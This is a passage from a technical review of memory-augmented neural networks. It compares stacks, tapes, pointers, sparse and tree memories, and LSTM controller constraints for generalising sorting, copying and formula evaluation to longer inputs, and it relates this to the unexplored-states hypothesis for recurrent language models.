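The controller only holds a number from 0 to 4 and perhaps an unfinished operation, so it has a small, fixed set of possible states. Longer formulas can make the stack deeper, but they don't add new controller states. Delétang and colleagues inspected a trained Stack-RNN and found that it used this procedure, pushing its latest result at each opening bracket, popping at each closing bracket, and leaving the stack unchanged at numbers and operators.

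### Matching tasks to machines

"Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy" groups 15 tasks by the simplest machine that can solve them, following the Chomsky hierarchy, a 1950s classification of formal languages. The easiest tasks need only a fixed number of states. For example, a machine can check whether a string contains an even number of ones with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Harder tasks need a stack, and the hardest need a tape with room for the whole input.

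The table gives the best score for each network, with the mean over random initialisations in brackets. All scores are percentages of correct symbols at lengths 41 to 500. Guessing would score 20% on the arithmetic and sorting tasks and 50% on the others.

| Task | Memory needed | LSTM | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of ones | two states | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
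| Bracketed arithmetic | stack | 59.2 (53.1) | 96.1 (75.8) | 95.4 (60.9) |
| Reverse a string | stack | 60.9 (59.5) | 100 (96.2) | 100 (90.7) |
| Duplicate a string | tape | 57.6 (56.5) | 52.8 (51.6) | 100 (90.0) |
| Add two binary numbers | tape | 55.5 (54.8) | 52.7 (50.9) | 100 (74.3) |
| Sort five symbols | five counters | 99.3 (79.4) | 78.1 (56.6) | 70.7 (33.6) |

The results match the grouping closely, except on sorting. The stack raises the best score on reversal from about 61% to 100% but doesn't help with duplication, where the tape does. The mean scores are less impressive, especially on bracketed arithmetic. A suitable memory makes it possible for a network to learn the right procedure, but in many training runs it still doesn't.

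Comparing best scores also slightly favours the Tape-RNN, because it had 180 runs per task, covering several numbers of tapes and extra computing steps, while the LSTM and the Stack-RNN had 30 each. But its mean scores on duplication and addition are far above the other networks' best scores, so the extra runs can't explain its lead on those tasks.

On sorting, by contrast, the plain LSTM does much better than the Stack-RNN and the Tape-RNN. Delétang and colleagues group sorting with the tape tasks because of its place in the hierarchy, although counting is enough to solve it. Both memory-augmented networks use a plain recurrent network as their controller, which scores only 27.9% on sorting by itself. When the researchers used an LSTM as the stack's controller instead, the best score rose to 99.2%, almost the same as for the LSTM alone, so the controller accounts for nearly all of the success.

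A plain LSTM trained on the same lists as Ofner and Kern's DNCs would show how much the external memory adds to their sorting scores. The comparison would need several runs, because the LSTM doesn't always learn to count accurately, even on a task that requires only counting, where its mean was 79.4% with a standard deviation of 21.9 points.

With an LSTM controller, the best score with a stack on bracketed arithmetic fell from 96.1% to 61.0%. Delétang and colleagues suggest that an LSTM doesn't always settle into a fixed set of states, so its cell state can combine with the stack's contents in ways that never occurred in training. The same problem could affect the DNC, whose controller is also usually an LSTM.

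### Why a DNC need not learn to use a stack

A DNC could store unfinished operations in free slots and follow the links backwards to retrieve them. This works for the formula above, where all the pushes come before all the pops, but fails when they alternate, as in 1 + ((2 · 3) − (4 + 1)).

Suppose the DNC stores "1 +" in slot 1 at the first opening bracket and an empty marker in slot 2 at the second. After working out 2 · 3, it retrieves the marker and no longer needs it. It then has to store "1 −", which should sit directly above "1 +" on the stack. There are two places it might go:

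- If the DNC reuses slot 2, the write deletes the link between slots 1 and 2. The new link should come from the slot written last, but that is slot 2 itself, and a DNC has no links from a slot to itself. "1 −" therefore has no link back to "1 +".
- If the DNC uses slot 3, the backward link leads to the discarded marker in slot 2. The controller has to recognise the marker as discarded and take another step back. A long formula can leave many discarded items in the way, and the network may not have enough steps to pass them all.

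The links record the order of writing, which differs from the order on a stack as soon as the network pops an item and pushes another. Yang and Rush (2016) also point out in *Lie-Access Neural Turing Machines* that a machine imitating a stack needs to be able to undo each movement exactly, and that the DNC does not guarantee that moving backwards along the links exactly reverses a move forwards.

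A DNC can work around this by labelling each item with its depth. It would store "1 +" with the label 1, overwrite the marker at depth 2 with "1 −", and look up the right label at each closing bracket. But the labels are a coordinate in He and Wu's sense, because deeper formulas need new ones. A fully bracketed logical formula of up to 15 symbols nests at most three deep, so a DNC trained on such formulas can reach zero error with three labels, and training would then not teach it a fourth.

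The results for copying show the same gap between what a DNC could do and what it learns. A DNC can copy any list that fits in its memory by following links forwards, but the one that Le and colleagues tested didn't learn this general procedure. It had 128 slots and copied lists of 9 digits perfectly, but it got only 54% of the digits right at length 10 and 11% at length 20, where guessing would get about 10%.

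A network with a built-in stack can still fail to generalise to longer inputs. When Delétang and colleagues trained Stack-RNNs to reverse strings shorter than 10 symbols, the networks failed on longer ones, apparently because they had memorised the short strings. With longer training strings, they learned to push and pop. A stack makes the general procedure easier to learn, but the training strings must still be long enough to discourage memorisation.

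### Pointers with random starting addresses

Le and colleagues designed a memory in which the network can reach any slot, but can't easily tie its movements to particular positions or data. In their pointer-augmented neural memory (PANM), an LSTM first reads the input and stores one vector for each element. Each slot has a ten-bit binary address, and neighbouring slots have consecutive addresses.

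During training, PANM picks the first address at random for every input. A list of ten digits might have addresses 0 to 9 one time and 700 to 709 the next. To copy a list, the network has to learn to add one to the current address. An address is also a coordinate, but the random starts make the network practise this step over all 1,024 possible values.

A small recurrent network, the pointer unit, moves the pointer. If $p_{t-1}$ is the previous pointer, $A[n]$ the address of slot $n$, $D$ cosine similarity and $g$ a small network that prepares addresses for comparison, the steps are:

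$$
\begin{aligned}
h_t &= \mathrm{GRU}(p_{t-1}, h_{t-1})\\
w_t[n] &= \frac{\exp D(h_t, g(A[n]))}{\sum_m \exp D(h_t, g(A[m]))}\\
p_t &= \sum_n w_t[n]\, A[n]
\end{aligned}
$$

The GRU is a simpler relative of the LSTM. The stored data $M$ doesn't appear in any of these formulas, so unfamiliar data can't affect how the pointer moves. PANM uses the weights $w_t$ to read from the data, $\sum_n w_t[n]\,M[n]$, and can then use the result as a key to search the whole memory by content. It runs two pointers in parallel, one starting at the first address and one at the last.

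The researchers tested PANM on two tasks that they call sorting, though only the first involves putting digits in order. In priority sort, each digit comes with a random priority, and the network has to output the digits in order of priority. In ID sort, each digit shares an identifying vector with one other digit, and the network has to output each digit's partner. Averaged over five lengths, PANM gets 67.8% of digits right on priority sort and 59.2% on ID sort. The best of the other networks at each length average 60.6% and 42.1%. The appendix gives the scores behind these averages, including the DNC's.

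| Task | Network | 10 (training) | 11 | 21 | 41 | 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority sort | PANM | 97 | 97 | 86 | 32 | 27 |
| | Best other | 97 | 96 | 57 | 30 | 23 |
| | DNC | 95 | 92 | 29 | 11 | 10 |
| ID sort | PANM | 100 | 100 | 56 | 25 | 15 |
| | Best other | 98 | 56 | 28 | 17 | 13 |
| | DNC | 35 | 36 | 23 | 17 | 13 |

The averages include length 10, which was in the training range. Without it, they fall to about 61% for PANM and 52% for the best other networks on priority sort, and to 49% and 29% on ID sort. PANM has a large advantage at length 21, but at length 41 it leads by only two points on priority sort, and the standard deviation between runs is seven points. The pointers therefore help up to about twice the training length, but much less beyond that.

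The DNC learned priority sort well at the training lengths but failed to generalise, falling to 29% at length 21. On ID sort, it got only 35% right at length 10, so it had barely learned the task.

PANM's own decline probably comes from small errors in the pointer. Le and colleagues found that the weights were sometimes spread over several addresses, and note that such errors accumulate over longer outputs. Their published formula also has no strength setting like the DNC's $\beta$, and its absence would limit how sharply the pointer can pick out one address among many. Although every address in a list of 81 appeared in training, the network was never trained to select from so many at once.

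### Reading only a few slots

*Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (Rae, Hunt and colleagues, 2016) keeps lookup by content but limits how many memory slots each step reads and writes. Its sparse access memory (SAM) reads only the few slots that best match the key, typically four or eight. It writes either to the slots it has just read or to the one it has left unused for longest. An index finds the matching slots without checking every slot. With a million slots, one forward and backward pass took SAM 7 milliseconds, against 12 seconds for an NTM.

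This speed allowed much longer training sequences. After training on associative recall at lengths up to 10,000, the network also worked at length 200,000. Both lengths are far beyond those in most of this literature, but the task suits the memory well. In this version, the network only has to return the value for a given key, so one accurate lookup is enough. Errors don't accumulate from one output to the next as they do in copying or sorting.

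The evidence on sorting is mainly about learning speed. On the 2014 priority sort task, SAM reached its final error much sooner than an NTM and a version of SAM that read every slot. In another experiment, Rae and colleagues lengthened the lists as training went on, and SAM progressed further than both. But they gave SAM two million slots and the other models 64, to equalise the computer memory needed for training. Some of SAM's lead may therefore come from having room for longer lists. Neither experiment tested lists longer than those used in training.

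The same team built a sparse version of the DNC, which keeps only a few links for each slot. With 2,048 slots, it ran about 440 times as fast as an ordinary DNC. It also solved all but one of the 20 bAbI tasks, a set of simple question-answering exercises.

### Moving through a continuous space

The movements of a soft tape are hard to undo. Suppose the head is at one position, and the controller moves it right with weight 0.8 and keeps it still with weight 0.2. If the controller then moves it left with the same weights, only 0.68 of the weight ends up at the starting position. The NTM has to sharpen its weighting repeatedly to counter this spreading.

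Yang and Rush replaced the row of slots with a continuous space, such as a plane. The head is a single point, and the controller moves it by a vector, say (0.3, 0.5). Moving by (−0.3, −0.5) brings it back exactly. Smooth movements that can be combined and undone like this form a Lie group, so they call the design Lie-access memory. Each write adds a new item at the write head's position. In the main version, an item's weight in a read is inversely proportional to its squared distance from the read head, so an item at distance 0.1 has 100 times the weight of an equally strong item at distance 1.

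Networks learned to sort 2 to 10 items by priority and were tested on 11 to 20. An answer counted as correct only if every symbol was right, including the end symbol. The network with memory arranged on a plane got 35% of answers right after training on 16,000 examples and 72% after training on 320,000. With memory on the surface of a sphere, the network got 100% right after training on the smaller set. The best comparison network, which looked items up by content, reached 22%. These are the best scores from a search over settings and three initialisations, and the comparison network closest to an NTM was a much simplified version.

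In one version of the sorting task, the sphere network wrote the items along an arc in order of priority and then read along the arc. The 2014 NTM appeared to do much the same with its fixed set of slots. A continuous space always has room for another item between two others, although items become harder to tell apart as they get closer.

The shape of the space also mattered for other tasks. When a network had to repeat a 20-symbol sequence, the sphere network wrote the symbols around a circle and read around it repeatedly. When tested on up to twice as many repeats as in training, it got up to 91% of answers completely right, while the plane network got none. On a task that required outputting the odd-numbered items and then the even-numbered ones, the plane network reached 95% and the sphere network 8% with the same reading method.

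### Searching a tree

In *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory*, Andrychowicz and Kurach (2016) arranged the memory as a binary tree. The leaves hold the input, one element per leaf. Every other node holds a summary of the two nodes below it, and the same small network computes every summary. To read, the model starts at the root and chooses left or right at each node until it reaches a leaf. It can then change that leaf, and it updates the summaries on the path back to the root.

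A tree is well suited to finding the smallest item. Suppose the leaves hold 5, 2, 7 and 3, and each node records the smallest unused number below it. The left node records 2, the right node records 3, and the root points left. The network goes to 2, outputs it and marks it as used. The left node now records 5, so the root points right, towards 3. In a small trained network, the researchers found a number in each node that showed which side held the smallest unused item.

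They trained the networks on inputs of up to 32 elements and tested them on 65 to 128, with a tree of 128 leaves. In the sorting task, each five-bit key had a five-bit value attached, and items with equal keys had to stay in their original order, so counting the keys wouldn't be enough. Andrychowicz and Kurach report the share of longer outputs with at least one wrong bit:

| Task | LSTM | LSTM with ordinary attention | LSTM with tree memory |
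|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Search a sorted list | 89% | 0.52% | 1.68% |
| Merge two sorted lists | 100% | 100% | 2.48% |
| Sort | 100% | 100% | 0.24% |
| Add two binary numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The structure of the tree helps to explain the strong sorting result. A path from root to leaf takes five choices in a tree with 32 leaves and seven in one with 128. A list four times as long therefore needs only two more choices per item, and the network makes every choice by the same rule.

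For search, the tree was faster than ordinary attention but less accurate. The researchers allowed the network only two visits to the memory, so it had to use something like binary search, while ordinary attention compared the query with every item.

On addition, the tree network made no errors within the training range but got every longer problem wrong. One likely reason is that the input gives one number after the other, so the distance between matching digits depends on the numbers' length, and the tree has no simple way to move by that distance. The Tape-RNN can do this by jumping the length of the input. Its best run scored 100% on a similar addition task, but the model did poorly at sorting.

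The researchers also built a version of the tree memory that blends the left and right branches instead of choosing one. It was slightly easier to train but generalised less well to larger memories. This suggests that choosing a single branch contributed to the results, as well as the tree itself.

### How much of the solution is built in

These designs can be criticised for building part of the solution into the network. The Tape-RNN's jump is the movement needed to duplicate a string. The tree starts with every input element in its own leaf, whereas a DNC has to learn what to store and where. PANM also stores the whole input automatically, and Le and colleagues say they designed ID sort to test its combination of pointers and lookup by content. PANM's lead over the DNC on that task is therefore weak evidence that it would do better on tasks with a different structure.

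The usual reply is that every network has some bias. Delétang and colleagues give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which has infinitely many possible continuations, so choosing one requires assumptions that don't come from the data. The LSTM's additive cell state favours counting, and the DNC's links favour recalling items in the order they were written. Without such biases, nothing would favour the general procedure over one that works only on short inputs.

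This reply is correct, but some biases are more specialised than others. Giving a network a stack is fairly modest help. The Stack-RNN still has to learn what to push, when to pop and how to do arithmetic modulo 5, and its mean score of 75.8% shows that many runs don't fully succeed. The same stack also works for reversing strings. A jump by the input's length is more specialised, but even with it, the Tape-RNN's best scores on binary multiplication and square roots are below 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

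Researchers can also help a network through its training data. For example, Faria and Candido Junior's NTMs learned from written-out intermediate steps, and the best run succeeded without a jump tailored to the input. Someone must already know the procedure to write out these steps, but needs only a rough idea of the task to choose a stack.

For a task with nested brackets, a stack with a simple controller is a better first choice than a DNC. For sorting items with attached data, tree-structured memory has the strongest results on lists much longer than those in training. The DNC makes more sense when the required order of access is unknown or varies between tasks, but its flexibility leaves more of the procedure for the controller to learn.

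## Choosing and constraining the controller

A well-chosen memory only helps if the controller uses it in a way that still works on longer inputs. In 2014, Graves and colleagues thought that the type of controller was perhaps the most significant choice in designing an NTM, and the same choice arises in designing a DNC. A stateful controller, such as an LSTM, carries its own state from step to step, which Graves and colleagues compared to the registers of a processor. A stateless controller is a feedforward network, which computes its outputs at each step from only the current input and the vectors that the read heads fetched at the previous step.

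An LSTM controller can count and remember without using the memory matrix, but on long inputs its cell state may drift into values it never took in training. A feedforward controller has no cell state to drift, but it has to store everything in the memory matrix, even something as small as which operation is waiting for its second value.

### What a controller can do without a state

The hand-made copier described earlier doesn't need a controller with a state. Each of its operations depends only on the input at that step, which is the start signal, a number, the end signal or nothing. A feedforward network can therefore carry out the procedure, and it will respond to a given input in the same way at step 500 as at step 5.

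Evaluating a formula is harder. In (F and (F or T)), the right response to the T depends on the "F or" before it. A DNC reads after it writes, so a feedforward controller could write "F or" to a reserved slot, read it back within the same step, and receive it with the next symbol. But this occupies a read head at every step. At a closing bracket, the network also needs the outer formula it set aside, which takes a second read head or an extra step. An LSTM can hold "F or" in its cell state and leave the heads free.

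A feedforward controller can generalise very well to longer sequences when the task suits it. *Neural Turing Machines* (2014) reported errors when an NTM copied 120 vectors after training on up to 20. *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks* (2016) repeated the experiment with the original design and a feedforward controller of 100 units. Training used only sequences with unequal numbers of ones and zeros, and testing used only sequences with equal numbers, so no test sequence could have occurred in training. At lengths up to 120, the worst output had one wrong bit, and the NTM never lost its place in the sequence. The 2014 errors therefore came at least partly from incomplete training rather than a limit of the NTM.

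### When the controller does the memory's work

An LSTM controller may also learn to solve part of the task without using the external memory. Its cell state is much smaller than the memory matrix but easier to use, because the network doesn't have to learn to write data, find it again and read it. On short training sequences, gradient descent can reduce the error considerably by storing some of the data in the cell state.

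In *Partially Non-Recurrent Controllers for Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, Taguchi and Tsuruoka (2018) found that some NTMs with LSTM controllers copied sequences partly correctly even though the read head never visited the slots where the write head had put the data. The information must have come through the controller's own state. All the poorly trained instances of this network showed the same pattern.

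Their remedy is to let the LSTM's state steer the heads but not reach the output directly. The controller produces two vectors. With $x_t$ as the input, $r_{t-1}$ as the last vectors read and $\varphi$ as a squashing function, they are

$$
\begin{aligned}
h'_t &= \varphi(W_x x_t + W_r r_{t-1} + b)\\
h_t &= \mathrm{LSTM}(x_t, r_{t-1}, h_{t-1}, c_{t-1})
\end{aligned}
$$

The vector $h_t$ controls reading and writing, as in an ordinary DNC, but the network's output depends only on $h'_t$ and on the vectors $r_t$ just read from memory. A symbol seen ten steps earlier can therefore reach the output only through memory. The first formula reuses the weights $W_x$, $W_r$ and $b$ with which the LSTM computes its candidate value, so the change adds no parameters.

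Taguchi and Tsuruoka trained ten networks of each type on six tasks, including copying, reversing and priority sort. They also tried a plain recurrent controller, which lacks the LSTM's gates and cell state. The table shows the total number of runs across all six tasks that ended with no wrong bits on 10,000 test sequences.

| Controller | NTM, of 60 runs | DNC, of 60 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 28 | 31 |
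| Plain recurrent | 41 | 33 |
| Plain recurrent, partly non-recurrent | 39 | 44 |
| LSTM | 18 | 18 |
| LSTM, partly non-recurrent | 43 | 27 |

The ordinary LSTM controller is the least reliable in both columns. It solved the copying task in only 3 of 10 runs with each memory, while the feedforward controller solved it in 10 runs with the NTM and 9 with the DNC. No run solved priority sort completely. The DNC with the partly non-recurrent LSTM had the lowest error on that task, at 4.4% of bits, compared with 8.3% for the ordinary LSTM.

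The test sequences were no longer than the training sequences (up to 20 vectors on most tasks), so these results don't measure length generalisation. They do suggest one reason for poor transfer to longer sequences: a network that holds part of a 20-vector list in its cell state has no obvious way to hold the same share of a 40-vector list.

Blocking the direct route also doesn't guarantee that the network will use the memory properly. When NTMs had to reverse a sequence, only 2 of 10 runs succeeded with the partly non-recurrent version of the plain controller, compared with 8 of 10 with the ordinary version. In the failed runs, the controller still kept part of the sequence in its state. It wrote that part to several slots at once, and the read head passed it from there to the output. Training was also less stable, so the results depended more on when it stopped.

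Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, had tried a similar controller, with a built-in route for copying the current input straight to the memory or the output, so that the LSTM inside it no longer had to hold the symbol in its own state. This suited tasks that only rearrange symbols, but they didn't consider it a general solution. The partly non-recurrent controller is more widely useful. On six of the bAbI question-answering tasks, it cut the DNC's mean error from 15.0% to 3.2%, compared with 19.1% for the feedforward controller.

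### How a cell state drifts

Ofner and Kern start from a different problem. An LSTM's cell state can grow without limit, so a longer input can push it to values that no training sequence reached. The weights that respond to the cell state were not trained on these values, so their effect there is largely a matter of chance.

Suppose one number in the cell state rises by 0.05 at every step while the network sorts a list. The number reaches 1.5 over the 30 steps of a 15-element list, and 10 over the 200 steps of a 100-element list. This can cause two kinds of trouble:

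- The rest of the network sees the cell state only through $h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$. With the output gate fully open, a cell value of 1.5 gives 0.91, 3 gives 0.995 and 10 gives practically 1. The network could tell step 10 from step 30 in training, but step 60 and step 200 now look almost the same.
- A single step can add or subtract at most 1. If the controller learned to bring the number back to zero by subtracting, two steps were always enough in training. From 10 it takes at least ten steps, and the controller has never needed to continue for that long. The forget gate could clear the number in one step, but the network may not have learned to use it for that.

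This can happen without the controller learning to count. A small, useless upward trend does not hurt performance on short sequences, so training is unlikely to remove it.

A feedforward controller has no state of its own to drift, but it can still receive unfamiliar values from memory. If the network keeps a count in a memory slot and adds one to it at every step, then on longer sequences the controller will read larger values than it ever did in training. The links and weightings can also blur over time.

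### State compression

Ofner and Kern keep the LSTM but restrict its cell state in two ways. State compression applies a tanh to the cell state at every step, before the LSTM passes it on. If $g_t$ is the candidate value that the LSTM would like to add, the update becomes

$$c_t = \tanh(f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t)$$

and every number in the cell state stays between −1 and 1, however long the input.

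Simple counting fails under this rule. If both gates are 1 and the controller adds 1 at every step, an ordinary cell goes through 1, 2, 3, 4. The compressed cell goes through 0.76, 0.94, 0.96, 0.96, so the third and fourth steps are nearly indistinguishable. Smaller additions only delay the problem, and if the controller adds 0.1 each time, the value levels off at about 0.61.

Compression also makes it harder to hold an exact number. With the forget gate at 1 and the input gate at 0, an ordinary cell would keep the value 0.9 indefinitely, but a compressed cell falls from 0.9 to 0.35 in ten steps because each tanh shrinks it. The controller can prevent this decay by adding 1 at every step, which keeps the cell near 0.96, or −1, which keeps it near −0.96. A compressed cell can therefore store a binary value for as long as necessary, but it is bad at storing counts. This is probably a good bias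 for a procedure that should work at any length, as long as it doesn't need a count.

### State regularisation

State regularisation leaves the LSTM's update alone and changes the training objective instead. It adds a loss term that draws together cell states that are already close. For two cell states from the same sequence, the distance is one minus their cosine similarity:

$$d(c_s, c_t) = 1 - \frac{c_s \cdot c_t}{\lVert c_s\rVert\,\lVert c_t\rVert}$$

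The loss on the states is the mean distance over the $k$ closest pairs, where $P_k$ is the set of those pairs, and training minimises a mixture of this and the ordinary loss on the task:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{(s,t)\in P_k} d(c_s, c_t), \qquad
\mathcal{L} = 0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}}
$$

Ofner and Kern used the 5 closest pairs. A smaller example, with three cell states and the 2 closest pairs, shows how the calculation works.

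| Pair | Cosine similarity | Distance | Among the 2 closest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.2 | yes |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.4 | yes |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | no |

The state loss is (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3. If training then moved the third state from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8), the two smallest distances would be 0.04 and 0.2, and the loss would fall to 0.12.

The reason for doing this is that a controller in the same state, with the same input and the same vectors from memory, always does the same thing. If the cell state after the eighth element is the same as after the fifth, the controller handles the ninth element just as it handled the sixth. A controller that keeps returning to a few states can continue in this way on a longer list without meeting anything new. (Ofner and Kern did find loops in the states of many networks that transferred well.)

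Restricting the loss to the closest pairs matters because the network could minimise a loss over every pair by making all the cell states identical, and the LSTM would then be no better than a feedforward controller. However, the restricted loss constrains the network quite weakly. A sequence of 30 steps has 435 pairs of states, and the loss is zero once the two states in each of five pairs point in exactly the same direction, regardless of the other 430 pairs.

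Cosine distance also ignores size. The states (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a distance of 0, so the constraint does not penalise a state that grows steadily in one direction, which is the simplest form of drift. Compression limits the size of the state but does not bring states together. The two constraints address different parts of the problem, so there is a good case for combining them.

Finding the closest pairs requires comparing every state with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of steps. Thirty steps give 435 pairs and 200 steps give 19,900. This would be a serious drawback for training on long sequences, but it matters less when training on short ones, because the state loss is used only during training.

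### Why the LSTM must pass on only its cell state

Both constraints act on the cell state $c_t$. But an ordinary LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, $c_t$ and $h_t$, and its gates read $h_{t-1}$. The output gate makes these two vectors partly independent. If a number in the cell state is 0.5 at two steps, and the output gate is 0.9 at one and 0.1 at the other, the values of $h_t$ are 0.42 and 0.05. The controller may then behave quite differently at the next step, even though the two cell states are the same.

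Drawing cell states together would therefore achieve little in an ordinary LSTM, because the network could keep the difference in $h_t$. Compressing $c_t$ is similarly limited because it constrains only part of what the controller carries forward, although the values of $h_t$ are already between −1 and 1.

Ofner and Kern solve this with a peephole LSTM, whose gates read the previous cell state $c_{t-1}$ directly. The controller carries nothing else from one step to the next, so constraining the cell state constrains the controller's whole state. Using a peephole LSTM also means the constrained controller differs from an ordinary LSTM in its wiring as well as its constraints, so either could cause a difference between the two in an experiment.

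The earlier *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) goes further by making a recurrent network move among a finite set of learned states. By design, the network can't drift, and it closely resembles the finite-state machines that solve the easiest tasks of Delétang and colleagues. The paper also covers balanced brackets, palindromes and copying, which need external memory. Ofner and Kern's regularisation has a similar name but is much gentler, because it encourages some states to coincide without fixing their number or values.

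### Results with 50 memory slots

The table gives the longest input at which the median of ten trials scored above 95%, after training on inputs of 5 to 15 elements. The last column is for a controller with both constraints.

| Task | LSTM | Feedforward | Both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 23 | 39 | 48 |
| Copy | 17 | 41 | 39 |
| Evaluate a formula | 32 | 0 | 29 |
| Search | 18 | 6 | 17 |
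| Circular shift | 16 | 8 | 16 |

The constraints roughly double the length that the network can handle on sorting and copying. On the other three tasks, they have no effect or a slightly negative one. With ten trials, a gap such as 18 against 17 or even 32 against 29 may well be noise, so these results suggest no gain rather than a loss.

The headline figure of 2.3 times longer inputs applies only to copying. In the table, the ratio is 2.1 for sorting and between 0.9 and 1 for the other tasks. Ofner and Kern acknowledge in the 2025 abstract that the improvements were not consistent across tasks.

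On copying, the feedforward controller reaches length 41, slightly further than the constrained LSTM, without any new method. This makes the headline result less impressive, and it fits the observation that copying needs no state. For copying alone, the feedforward controller would be the better choice.

Removing the LSTM hurts performance on formulas, search and the circular shift. The feedforward controller falls below 95% on search beyond length 6 and on the circular shift beyond length 8, both well within the training range. On formulas, its median trial does not pass at any length. The network never learned these tasks properly, so long inputs are not the cause of these failures.

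The constrained LSTM's main advantage is that it does reasonably well on all five tasks. It is the best on sorting and within three elements of the best on the rest. The ordinary LSTM is far behind on sorting and copying, and the feedforward controller is far behind on the other three. The constrained LSTM is therefore the safest choice when it isn't clear in advance whether a task needs a state.

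A feedforward controller can't use the shortcut of sorting with five counters, because it has no cell state to keep them in, so it has to use the memory. The DNC with this controller sorted up to 39 elements, well past the training range, which shows that a DNC can learn to sort with its memory. The constrained network sorted up to 48 elements, just below the number of memory slots, which suggests that it also stores the elements in memory and fails when it runs out of room. Adding slots after training allowed it to handle much longer inputs.

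The constraints help with copying and sorting, which can work without any record of position, but not with search or circular shift. Search depends on the length of the list and circular shift on its midpoint, so both seem to require a number that grows with the input. Compression removes the easiest way of keeping such a number, state regularisation encourages the controller to discard information about how far it has come, and neither supplies an alternative.

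The case for constraining the controller is weaker for formulas. A controller could evaluate them with a small set of states and a stack, so the constraints might help, but a DNC has no stack, and building one from slots and links is difficult with any controller. The unconstrained LSTM also already reaches 32, about twice the training maximum, so drift may not be what limits it.

The gains on sorting and copying are consistent with the drift explanation but don't prove it. Taguchi and Tsuruoka's explanation, that LSTMs do part of the computation in their own state, predicts much the same results, because a feedforward controller can't do that and a compressed cell state has less room for data. One could distinguish the two explanations by running an unconstrained DNC on a long list and, partway through, replacing its cell state with one from a short list at the same stage of the procedure.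 The network should recover if drift is the problem, but perform worse if the cell state was holding part of the data.

### The unexplored states hypothesis

Research on current language models has produced a more general version of the drift explanation, with better evidence. Some of these models are recurrent. They compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size, so they can in principle continue for ever, but many of them get much worse beyond the length of their training texts. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied four such architectures, mainly Mamba-2. The core of these models has the form

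$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. The state normally starts at zero.

A model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) only encounters the states that arise in the first 2,048 steps, starting from a state of zero. The unexplored states hypothesis is that a model fails on longer texts when its state reaches values outside this set. With enough training, the model fits closely to the states that arose in training and handles others badly.

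Several findings fit this account. Models trained on longer texts transferred better. One Mamba-2 model, with 85 million parameters and trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, began to fail on longer texts only after at least 7.5 times the training that a common rule recommends for its size. An architectural limit would have been there from the start, so the late failure looks like overfitting. In the published 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 model, the spread of values in the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048.

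The most convincing evidence comes from changing the starting state. If the hypothesis is right, a model doesn't need long training texts. It only needs to practise from the kinds of states that long texts produce. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu gave published Mamba-2 models 100 further training steps with four different methods:

| Starting state | Result on longer texts |
|---|---|
| Random noise | slight help for the 370-million-parameter model, none for the two larger ones |
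| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | worked for 370 and 780 million parameters, failed for 1.3 billion |
| The final state of another text | worked for all three, up to 32,000 tokens |
| The final state of the previous part of the same text | worked for all three, up to 32,000 tokens |

Models do better when their starting states are closer to real ones. Starting from another text's final state, a method called state passing, worked about as well as continuing the same text, so the benefit came from the states themselves, not from seeing long texts in pieces. Training still started from a zero state 10% of the time to keep the models good at ordinary beginnings. After 500 further training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on texts of 2,000 tokens worked on texts of 128,000.

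"Worked" here means that the model predicted the next token at later positions at least as well as at the best position within the training length. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu point out that a model could meet this requirement by using only the last 2,000 tokens, so they added tasks that require information from further back.

One task was copying, so the results can be compared directly with the work on DNCs. Without state passing, small Mamba-2 models trained from scratch on sequences of 50 to 100 symbols got 27% of the symbols right on sequences of 300. State passing raised this to 47%. The improvement is large, but more than half of the symbols are still wrong at three times the maximum training length. Copying requires a fixed-size state to hold the whole sequence, so capacity may now be a limit as well as unfamiliar states.

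### From the language models to the DNC

The hypothesis applies naturally to a DNC, because an LSTM controller also computes its next action from an input and a state, and training on short lists covers only some of the states that longer lists produce. It also corrects one part of the drift explanation. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that models trained with state passing had larger states than the originals at almost every position, yet still generalised to longer sequences. Large values did no harm as long as they had occurred in training and their distribution stayed about the same at later positions.

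State compression limits the size of the cell state, but that alone doesn't keep the state close to those seen in training. For example, a state of two numbers could move around a circle by 3 degrees per step, with both numbers always between −1 and 1. A training sequence of 30 steps would cover about a quarter of the circle, and a longer one would continue into the rest, where the controller hasn't been trained. State regularisation is closer to what the hypothesis requires, since it encourages the state to return to earlier values. That may be why the combination looks sensible, though a test would have to compare the cell states themselves on short and long inputs, not just their size.

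The hypothesis could also explain the choice of checkpoints. If long training makes a network fit the states of short inputs too closely, weights from earlier in training may transfer better. Ofner and Kern chose their checkpoints by the loss at length 30, so they may have selected weights from before the fit became too close.

Other parts of the evidence may not carry over, because Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested neither LSTMs nor networks with an external memory. In the models they studied, the new state is a linear function of the old one, while an LSTM's gates also depend on its previous state. They expect recurrent models outside their formula to behave similarly, but did not study them.

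State passing would also need some adaptation for a DNC. In a language model, the state at the end of one text is a plausible state for the middle of the next, because the texts are much alike. A DNC that has just finished sorting is in quite a different state from one that has read half a list. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu met this problem in a task where the model has to find a five-digit number hidden in filler text. The state just after the number appears might be a bad starting point, so they used fitted noise instead. With this method, a model with 780 million parameters found the number without error in texts of 256,000 tokens. For a DNC, a state from the middle of reading another list might be a better starting point than the final state.

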